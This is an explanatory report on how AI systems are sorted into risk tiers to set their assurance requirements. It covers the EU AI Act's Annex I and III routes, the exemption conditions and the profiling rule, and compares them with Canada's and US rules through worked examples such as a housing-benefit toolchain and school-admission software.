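# Classifying AI systems into risk tiers to decide how much assurance each one needs

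## What risk tiers are and why assurance is allocated by them

A risk tier is a class of AI systems that face the same assurance requirements because a government or organisation judges their risk to be similar. Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe and fair for its use, for example by testing, review, audit and monitoring. An international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, treats assurance as justified confidence in a claim about a system, supported by argument and evidence. Producing the evidence may take months of testing and an outside assessor for a system in a top tier, while the rules may require no evidence for one in a bottom tier.

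Three government schemes work this way. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, bans some AI practices and sets strict requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which assigns each automated decision system to one of four impact levels. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to follow extra practices for "high-impact AI". That term replaced "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", the labels that appear in Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues' *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026). The AI Act binds companies as well as public bodies, while the Canadian and US rules bind only government.

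### Systems, harms and risk

The AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). Both a spam filter and software that examines visa applications can fit this definition. Gasiola's 2025 legal analysis of the Act, *Rebuilding the pyramid*, attributes the need for tiers to this breadth. If requirements applied to every system that met the definition, they would cover many that pose no threat to anyone.

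The provider develops a system, or pays someone else to, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and the employer that runs the software is a deployer. A ministry that builds a tool for its own staff is both. The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which is the use it describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

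In the AI Act, harm means damage to health, safety or fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. Many organisations multiply the two, so a remote chance of a death can get the same score as a frequent small loss.

A probability also means little until someone specifies which event it refers to, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. Suppose a benefits system wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000. Any single applicant is very unlikely to be wrongly rejected, but if the system decides two million claims a year, we should expect about 200 wrongful rejections annually.

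Harms to rights are harder to grade. Some legal scholars object that an action either violates a right or does not, so grading violations from trivial to serious misunderstands what rights are. Gasiola and colleagues reply that the Act already weighs intrusions against purposes. For example, it bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is the same. They think quantification can fit into that weighing if severity comes first. Their reply shows that lawmakers make such trade-offs, but it doesn't provide a number for classifying systems. They also found no official method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines.

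Inherent risk is the risk before counting safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. One practical reason to choose the tier by inherent risk is that if a promised safeguard were enough to lower the tier, nobody might ever test it. For example, a hospital may promise that a doctor will check every output of its triage software, but part of assurance is establishing whether the doctor does. Residual risk matters once the tier is chosen. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce residual risk to an acceptable level.

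### Limited expert time and the two sorting errors

Few people can test a model for discriminatory errors or judge whether a safety argument holds. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* that independent assurance firms struggle to find people with the right skills and to keep pace with AI development. If these people spend time assessing a spam filter, they have less time to assess a visa system.

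Any rule for sorting systems into tiers can make two kinds of error. Under-classification places a system in a lower tier than its risk warrants, so a dangerous system gets too little scrutiny. Over-classification places a system in too high a tier, so reviewers spend time on a harmless one. When the number of reviewers is fixed, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

Suppose a ministry runs 400 AI systems, 20 of them dangerous, and its reviewers can examine 40 a year in depth. If they pick at random, they will find two of the dangerous ones on average. A sorting rule that flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones would flag 18 dangerous systems and 38 harmless ones. That is 56 in all, more than the reviewers can examine in a year. A narrower rule that flags 75% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the harmless ones would flag 34, which the reviewers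 can handle, but five dangerous systems would go without an in-depth review. Under either rule, most of the flagged systems are harmless because harmless systems are so much more common. A high share of reviews that find no danger is therefore weak evidence that a rule is too strict.

Classifying a system too high and classifying it too low harm different people. A provider notices at once when a rule puts its product in too high a tier, because it bears the cost of compliance. A job applicant rejected by a system in too low a tier may never learn that the system existed. Gasiola adds that uncertainty also burdens companies, because one that cannot tell which tier applies must either meet the stricter requirements or risk a penalty.

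Classification errors are also unlikely to be random, because obligations grow with the tier, which gives providers and deployers a reason to seek a lower one. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company that controls the method of measurement adjusts that method, or the measured features of its system, until the result falls below the threshold. Fear of fines pushes some cautious firms to classify their systems higher instead. Gasiola and colleagues base their argument on incentives and do not estimate how often companies behave like this.

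### Where tiers come from

Engineers sorted systems by risk long before they worried about AI. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a function that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety. It sets 71 objectives for level A and none for level E. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa, but puts it in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm to health.

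Aviation is the most instructive case for AI. DO-178C assigns software a level based on how severe a failure would be, and that level determines how much checking the software gets. It leaves out likelihood because engineers can't reliably predict how often complex software will fail. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act in much the same way, putting severity first.

These fields also have failure data, which AI often lacks. Manufacturers record how often relays and valves break, and investigators publish the causes of aircraft crashes. When the European Commission drafted the AI Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) finds the Act more open to interpretation than the medical device rules, probably because the device rules build on decades of practice under an earlier directive. AI also has no agreed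 target to measure against. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certification method, no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, whereas engineers can design to the hundred million hours in IEC 61508.

Tiering also depends on a system having a fixed use, as a brake controller does. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that tiers presuppose stable boundaries and stable behaviour, while organisations constantly repurpose and recombine AI systems. A model that looks low-risk alone can do serious damage as one step in a longer chain of decisions, and a company can split or rebrand a high-risk system to keep it below a threshold. This conceptual objection is strong for a general-purpose model, which can serve many uses that nobody knows at release, but much weaker for image-analysis software inside a scanner, whose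 use is nearly as settled as the scanner's.

### Lists and criteria

List-based classification places a system in a tier because its use appears on a written list. The main example is the AI Act's Annex III, which groups high-risk uses under eight areas such as employment and law enforcement. A list is quick to apply and fairly predictable. Two companies selling the same kind of product should get the same answer, and an outsider can often check it without seeing inside the system. But Gasiola describes this approach as an abstract risk assessment, in which lawmakers judge a whole class of uses in advance and cannot take account of a particular system or setting. A system that poses real danger in an unlisted use therefore falls into the bottom tier. Gasiola considers this a significant loophole because the Act offers no clear way to move such a system up based on its own risk.

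Criteria-based classification rates features of a system's context and impact, such as severity, reversibility and the number of people affected. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, on twelve dimensions with three bands each. On autonomy, an agent falls in the lowest band if a human must be involved in every action and in the highest if it runs with no real-time oversight. Other dimensions cover how many systems the agent can reach, how long it keeps its memory and how sensitive its data is. This method gives a tier even to an agent with a completely novel use. But somebody has to make twelve judgements, and if the team that built the agent makes them, it has an interest in the result.

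Most real schemes mix the two methods. The AI Act starts from the list but lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. Even the Act's list of banned practices requires some rating, because the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. US policy combines a general definition of high-impact AI with a list of uses that agencies must presume are high-impact. Canada's scheme comes closest to using criteria alone, although its directive first specifies which kinds of decision need a score.

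### Why the AI Act is not a four-layer pyramid

The European Commission describes the AI Act as having four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, transparency (often called "limited") and minimal. The usual diagram is a pyramid, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025) still included one after its October 2026 update. Gasiola suggests that it probably derives from the five-level pyramid that Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended in 2019. The diagram implies that every system belongs to exactly one level and that lower levels carry lighter duties.

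The third layer consists of separate transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act, which depend on what a system does or produces and apply whatever its tier. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, and must label deepfakes.

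A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is presumptively high-risk because recruitment is an Annex III use. Since it talks to people, its provider must also make sure they know it is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) refer to four risk categories in the second paragraph, but explain in the twenty-fifth that systems under Article 50 may also be high-risk.

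The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for marking the output of older systems, while the requirements for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. For the sixteen months in between, the interview chatbot has to meet only the transparency duties. A company that uses the pyramid to classify the chatbot as "limited risk" would be unprepared when the heavier Annex III requirements start.

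Scholars disagree about how to draw the tiers instead. Gasiola removes the transparency layer and adds one for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk. These systems are not quite minimal-risk, because the provider must still document its assessment and, in the Act as published in 2024, register the system. Gasiola and colleagues use three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. Schnitzer and colleagues, who built an online classification tool for practitioners, kept the four familiar categories but let a system be both high-risk and limited-risk. Gasiola rejects such double labels, arguing that a tier should determine a single set of rules. The disagreement is about how to draw the tiers, since the same duties apply to the interview chatbot in each version. Whoever classifies it must determine its tier and, separately, which transparency duties apply. The Act's rules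 for general-purpose models also apply alongside the tiers, before anyone has settled on a use for the model.

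## Defining the system and the use to be classified

Anyone who classifies an AI system must first decide what counts as the system and what it is for. This step often determines the tier, because the same model can have uses that fall into different tiers. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for example, software is high-risk if it ranks job applicants, but not if it only sends them a personalised acknowledgement email.

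In several of the Commission's recruitment examples, the classification depends on small differences in use that nobody could detect by inspecting the model. Software that only writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but software that works out the required qualifications itself is high-risk. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not high-risk when the jobseeker runs it, but an employment agency's tool that recommends vacancies to jobseekers is.

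*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowing an agent's design is little help in working out which rules apply, because most agents share one design, a language model that calls other software. The rules depend on the field the agent works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect.

### Model, system, use or decision process

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system adds the interface, data, instructions and connected tools that make the model usable. The argument for classifying models is that a flaw in one recurs in every system built on it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which its provider can prevent more reliably than dozens of downstream developers can. But the provider cannot foresee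 every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models and applies its risk tiers to systems. Both sets of rules apply to an agent built on another company's model, and the duties may fall on two companies.

A system is easier to classify because it has a provider and an assessor can test it as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hazards can emerge from interactions between subsystems, people and their surroundings, so testing the whole system matters.

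It is less clear when two systems count as the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a vendor that offers face-recognition systems to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no criterion for deciding whether these are one system or two, which matters because test results for one may not hold for the other. Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements and meet them to the same degree. The difference in speed then matters only if speed is one of the requirements. The proposal is philosophical, and Ferrario has not tried it on real compliance work.

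Classifying by use follows from the idea that risk comes from what people rely on a system to do. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates a use by its influence, which is the weight the system's output carries compared with other evidence, and its consequence, which is what could follow from a wrong decision. Consequence depends on the severity and probability of harm, and on whether anyone would notice the error in time. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) also selects the relevant risks by use, but has assessors look for them in every part of the system.

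The description of a use has to include the conditions in which the system will work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) asks assessors to define the field of application and how much of the system they are assessing before they list hazards. One of its examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. "Detecting skin cancer" is too vague to reveal that hazard, but adding "in patients of all skin tones" makes it clear. Classifying by use can be a lot of work, since a company with one general assistant may have hundreds of uses to assess.

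The widest unit is the whole decision process, everything that people and machines do between an application and its outcome. Classifying at this level takes in harms that no single component causes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents work in real settings. But a decision process may involve several suppliers and many officials, and none of them has evidence for the whole process.

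A practical compromise is to classify a system in a particular use, and to define the system to include every component whose output reaches the decision.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act bases a system's risk tier on the provider's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from this purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, if a provider sells a tool for summarising meetings and a manager uses it to grade staff, the grading is misuse even if it was easy to predict.

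Foreseeable misuse does not by itself put a system in the high-risk tier. The Commission states in its draft that a system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The provider makes this assessment before release, whether or not anyone later uses the system that way. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their products narrowly. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether authorities must accept such a description or may look at how people use the system.

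Under the Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where the system is capable of those uses and they are reasonably foreseeable. A provider that advertises an assistant for "every task in your business" would therefore be supplying a high-risk system, even if the advertisement never mentioned a high-risk use such as recruitment.

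A disclaimer does not help if the provider's marketing promotes the use that the disclaimer rules out. For example, the terms of service may prohibit screening job applicants while a video on the provider's website shows a personnel manager using the system to do that. The Commission would still treat the system as high-risk. To keep the system out of that tier, the provider must describe the limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

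This approach makes intended purpose harder to distinguish from misuse. The Act defines misuse as falling outside the intended purpose even when it is foreseeable, whereas under the draft a foreseeable use can become part of the intended purpose because the provider failed to exclude it. This prevents providers of general assistants from avoiding the high-risk tier by not saying what their products can do, but it could also place in that tier many assistants that nobody uses for anything dangerous.

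Gardhouse and colleagues read the Commission's passage on disclaimers more strictly than its wording requires. They take a disclaimer to fail if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, whereas under the Commission's wording it fails if the provider's presentation "effectively provides for or promotes such uses". The two tests could give different results for a capable assistant whose terms prohibit screening applicants and whose marketing never mentions that use.

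The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year.

An effective disclaimer moves responsibility to the customer. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant. A company that screened CVs with Copilot anyway could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Normally the original provider would have to give that company technical documentation and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note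 that the 2026 amendments lift this duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The customer would then have to show that the system is safe while knowing little about how it works.

### Components and agents

Providers might also try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a system into parts. To prevent this, the European Commission proposes to assess several AI systems as one if they belong to a larger system and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A part that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. A procedural part can remain exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the decision.

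The same rule covers agents that carry out linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph of the draft omits this condition. Read literally, it would deny an exemption to interview-scheduling software just because it was part of an agentic system. The earlier paragraph is the better guide because it bases the tier on the purpose of the linked actions.

Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. Under the Commission's rule, a provider could not exclude the email drafting from the high-risk system by calling it clerical, because it is part of the same selection process. A separate program that only acknowledges applications would remain exempt.

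*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a fixed intended purpose does not suit agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it runs and its developer cannot foresee them. The objection is weak for the recruitment agent, whose purpose is clear even if the order of its steps is not. It is stronger for a general assistant with a web browser and access to a company's files, which could end up doing almost anything. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory shows what the agent is able to do, though it doesn't predict what the agent will do. For example, it would show that an agent without access to the applicant database cannot rank the people in it.

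### Canada's unit is the decision

Canada decides which systems to regulate based on the decisions they are used for. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer has the final say. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive also covers pilots that contribute to decisions about real people.

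A system can fall within the directive whatever technique it uses, including hand-written rules, statistical regression and generative AI, if it replaces or assists human judgement. Systems that produce a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's information for an officer are in scope. Software that applies an age limit fixed by regulation or checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is out of scope.

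The Canadian and EU approaches can therefore treat the same tool differently. The Commission's draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. In Canada, software is in scope if its summary helps an officer decide on eligibility. A points formula that officials devised from experience may also be in scope in Canada but fall outside the AI Act, which covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

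Being in scope has a smaller consequence in Canada, however. The department must first complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that may still assign the system to the lowest impact level. A system that the AI Act classes as high-risk must meet all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Canada can therefore cover more systems.

### Three tools and one benefit decision

A hypothetical welfare agency handles 50,000 housing benefit claims a year and buys three tools from three vendors. A document reader takes figures from scanned payslips and tenancy agreements. A summariser condenses each claimant's file to half a page. A scorer estimates how likely each claim is to need further checks. Officers make every decision, and they deal with the low-scoring claims first.

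Each vendor can describe its tool as office help. The reader and summariser resemble tools the Commission would exempt, since it accepts that converting scans to text and summarising reports can be procedural tasks. The scorer is harder to justify exempting, even if its vendor calls it workload management. The Commission treats tools that prioritise benefit applications or flag them for investigation as high-risk because they affect whether and when people receive their money.

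One tool's mistakes can also carry over to the others. Suppose that the reader gets 99% of fields right and each claim has 30 fields. If errors are independent, about 74% of claims (0.99³⁰) would have no errors, and about 13,000 claims a year would have at least one misread field. Most of these errors may be trivial, but on one claim the reader misreads a monthly income of €1,200 as €7,200. The summariser then reports that the claimant earns too much to qualify, and the scorer marks the claim for further checks. The summary and the score appear to the officer to confirm each other, although both rest on the same misread digit.

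Under the Commission's draft, the three tools form one high-risk system because their joint output materially influences the decision. A separate copy of the reader that only sorted the agency's post would not be part of that system. In Canada, either the summary or the score alone would bring the process under the directive.

The provider of the combined system is harder to identify because no vendor supplied that system. The most likely candidate is the agency, which connected the tools and put them to use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities divide along the supply chain.

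### The facts to record

Whoever classifies a system should write down the facts behind the decision so that someone else can check it. Ferrario asks for statements of intended purpose that are precise enough to test. "Supports case management" fails that standard because almost any software would fit the description. The table lists five facts to record, using the housing benefit example.

| Fact | What to record | Housing benefit example |
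|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task, the setting, the components included and any excluded uses | Reads, summarises and scores new housing benefit claims; not for fraud prosecutions |
| People affected | Those whom the output concerns, including people who never use the system | Claimants and their households, some of whom have documents in other languages |
| Role in the decision | What the output changes, and what other evidence the decision-maker sees | Sets the order of claims and provides the summary that officers read first |
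| Scale | The number of decisions and people over a stated period | 50,000 claims a year |
| Who can override it | The person's role, authority, time and access to the original evidence | Case officers, who can open the scanned documents and disregard the score |

The last entry should describe what officers do in practice as well as what the manual allows. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, so a provider cannot lower the tier simply by adding a human reviewer. It can still affect whether an exemption applies, because that depends partly on how much the output influences the decision. An officer who has four minutes per claim and rarely opens the scans has the authority to override the score but is unlikely to notice that the income is wrong.

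## Checking a system against a list of high-risk uses

Once the facts about a system are on record, the provider should confirm that its software is an AI system and that the AI Act does not ban the practice, since assurance cannot make a banned practice legal. The provider can then compare the system with the Act's lists of EU product safety laws (Annex I) and uses of AI (Annex III). A match with either list can make the system high-risk.

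The check always starts with Annex I, moves to Annex III, and ends with an exemption for some systems that match Annex III. The exemption does not apply to Annex I, so the maker of a surgical robot cannot leave the high-risk tier by arguing that its safety software performs only a small procedural task.

### The product-safety route

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft. The European Commission reads it as requiring two things. The AI system must be a regulated product in its own right or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which normally means that an outside body checks it before sale. The same conditions apply whether the AI comes with the product or is added later through a software update.

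The second condition depends on the tiers in the older laws. For example, diagnostic software in class IIa of the Medical Device Regulation needs an outside assessment, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. A product in a class that manufacturers always certify themselves is not high-risk by this route, however much AI it contains.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, as with software that stops a machine when conditions become dangerous. It is also a safety component if its failure would create such danger, whatever its purpose. The Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits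 is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill. The failure test is harder for a provider to influence than the purpose test because it depends on what could go wrong, not on how the provider describes the product.

The European Union narrowed this route in its 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, automation or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The fuel-saving software still counts because of that exception. A product that needs an outside check only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, does not meet the second condition.

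A product can be high-risk on this route without an outsider having examined it. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Products that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The European Union kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

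The amendments also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already covered cars and aircraft. AI in these products can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly, and the requirements come through the sector's own law. For machinery, the European Union instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of AI-controlled presses would therefore look up the system's risk tier in the AI Act and the requirements for that tier in the Machinery Regulation.

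### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. Each of its eight areas contains a short list of uses. The table condenses these lists from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; categorising them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
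| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Deciding admission; evaluating learning; assessing the level of education a person should get; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people; managing them at work |
| Essential services | Deciding eligibility for public benefits; scoring people's credit; pricing life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
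| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim or an offender; lie detection; evaluating evidence; profiling in criminal investigations |
| Migration | Lie detection; assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay; examining visa and asylum applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges or dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

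The list is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in one of these areas. A school's timetabling software, for example, is used in education but performs none of the four education uses on the list. Adding a new use requires a formal amendment, however dangerous that use is.

Small differences in how a system works can determine whether it matches an entry on the list. At an automated border gate, software that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip only verifies identity, which the biometrics entry excludes. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the Commission treats the system as remote biometric identification.

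Some entries depend on who uses the system and on whose behalf. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement entry. If a police force had delegated the task to the firm, the system would fall under that entry.

Credit scoring is high-risk only when it evaluates natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The Commission's draft is unclear about sole traders, who are legally the same as their businesses. It counts them as natural persons even in their commercial activity, but in one of its examples, scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not count as evaluating a natural person if the system uses only business data. Until the Commission resolves this, a lender that scores sole traders would be safer assuming that its system is on the list.

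A use listed in Annex III may still be unlawful. Police software that fits a listed use, for example, may breach data protection law or a national ban.

### Why a human reviewer does not lower the tier

Adding a human reviewer does not take a use off the Annex III list. The Commission reasons that review does not change what the system is used for. Software that ranks visa applicants, for example, still helps examine their applications even if an officer signs each decision.

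The structure of the Act supports this reading. Human oversight is one of its requirements for high-risk systems, so if oversight were enough to take a system out of the tier, a provider could avoid all the other requirements by meeting that one.

Human work matters to the exemption only as evidence of what the system itself does. A tool that polishes the wording of an officer's finished decision has a smaller role than a tool that proposes the decision, and the officer's earlier work helps prove that the tool's role was smaller.

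### The four conditions for exemption

A system on the Annex III list has to meet at least one of four conditions to qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The European Commission explains each condition with examples and says providers should interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that scans visa files, converts them to text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can qualify. It stops qualifying if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", because an officer may then read the "less useful" ones less carefully or not at all. A tool that returns incomplete forms to applicants can also qualify.

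The second condition covers improvements to work that a person has already completed. The Commission accepts software that flags contradictions in a finished decision or links its conclusions to the evidence. It does not accept software that checks a person's plan and produces a substantially different one, because that replaces the person's work. The improvement also must not change the rights or economic position of anyone the decision affects.

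The third condition covers software that looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. A benefits office might use it to find eligibility decisions that differ from earlier ones in similar cases. Officials must complete their assessments first, and the software may not propose outcomes in live cases. Its findings can still lead to a changed decision, but only if someone properly reviews the case, including the evidence behind the original assessment. This is a larger role than the other conditions allow.

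The fourth condition covers preparation for an assessment. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify for the exemption, because it supplies general information and does not analyse the claim. If the tool recommends an outcome or evaluates the claim, the Commission considers its role decisive and the tool no longer exempt.

The Act presents this as an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but on the Commission's reading, it does not depend on measuring that risk. A system that meets a condition may be exempt even if some risk remains, and a provider cannot obtain an exemption by showing through tests that its system is harmless. The conditions work as a second list, one of tasks, which a provider interprets in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision.

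People can disagree about how that principle applies. A search tool that ranks one document first and puts another on page six may affect what an officer reads, even though it recommends nothing. Whether this influence is "material" depends on how officers work, which a provider may know little about before release.

### Profiling removes the exemption

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, work performance or likely behaviour. Any AI system is automated, so a provider only has to check whether it uses personal data to evaluate people.

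Using personal data does not by itself count as profiling. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. The Commission also says that customs software does not profile people when it uses a shipment's route and description to estimate whether the goods break the rules, because it evaluates the goods.

The people a system profiles do not have to be the people the decision is about. In another of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find hiring decisions that depart from company practice. The software could meet the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and remains high-risk.

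This makes the exemption under the third condition easy to lose. From the same data, a system might report that twelve exam marks differ from the usual pattern, which is about the marks, or that one teacher marks boys more harshly than girls, which is about the teacher. A provider that wants the exemption has to design the output to describe decisions and not the people who made them, which could make it less useful to a school trying to correct unfair marking.

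The housing benefit scorer from the previous section is also very likely to be profiling, because it evaluates claimants when it predicts which of them need further checks. Under the rule, no exemption would then be available, even though its vendor might call it preparation because officers make every decision.

### School applications: sorting and ranking

Suppose a city uses software to sort 6,000 applications to its secondary schools. The software reads scanned forms and letters, works out which grade each child is applying for and puts the application in the folder for that grade. Admissions staff read everything in each folder and decide whom to admit.

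The software is an AI system if it has to infer the grade from varied documents. A simple rule that copied the grade from a fixed field in an online form would probably fall outside the Act. The software is not a regulated product or part of one, so Annex I does not apply. Admission to schools is on the Annex III list, but the software is not high-risk because it qualifies for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Commission uses almost this case as an example of such a task. The software applies predefined categories and does not evaluate whether a child is suitable. It also does not profile the children, because it draws no conclusion about them beyond the grade they asked for.

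The next year, the provider adds a feature that uses the same documents to predict how well each child will do, and lists the applications in each folder from strongest to weakest. The staff still read every application and make the decisions.

The use still falls under the same entry in Annex III, but none of the four conditions applies any longer. Ranking applicants is a value judgement, not a procedural task. The staff have not yet completed any assessment, so the software has no finished work to improve or finished decisions to compare. It also evaluates each case, which goes beyond preparation. Even if one of the conditions applied, it would not exempt the software, because predicting a child's school performance is profiling. The software is now high-risk, although the model, the documents and the people making the decisions may be unchanged.

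Other changes would be harder to classify. Listing applications by date of arrival looks procedural because it evaluates nobody, but if the schools fill places in that order, a child whose form the software dates wrongly could lose a place. The sorting version has a similar weakness, because a misread form may put a child's application in the wrong folder. If the software misreads one form in 200, it will misread 30 children's forms a year. The Act does not require an exempt system to be tested for such errors, but the city would still be wise to count them.

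### What an exempt provider must still do

The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and no authority has to approve the decision in advance. The provider must document its assessment before release, and an authority can ask for the document at any time. According to the Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the use is on the Annex III list, state which exemption condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone.

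The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database, a duty the European Union calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The 2026 amendments kept this duty but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to include a summary of its reasons or name the member states where it has supplied the system, but it still has to state which of the four conditions it relies on.

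A school that wants to buy the sorting software can therefore look it up and see that the provider claims it performs a narrow procedural task, but the provider does not have to give its reasons in the entry. The school should ask for the full assessment before signing a contract. Authorities can reclassify a system that does not qualify and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements.

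### Application dates and the status of the guidelines

The requirements for systems on the Annex III list apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

A high-risk system that a provider supplied before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off applies to the type and model, so one lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies. A vendor that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. However, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

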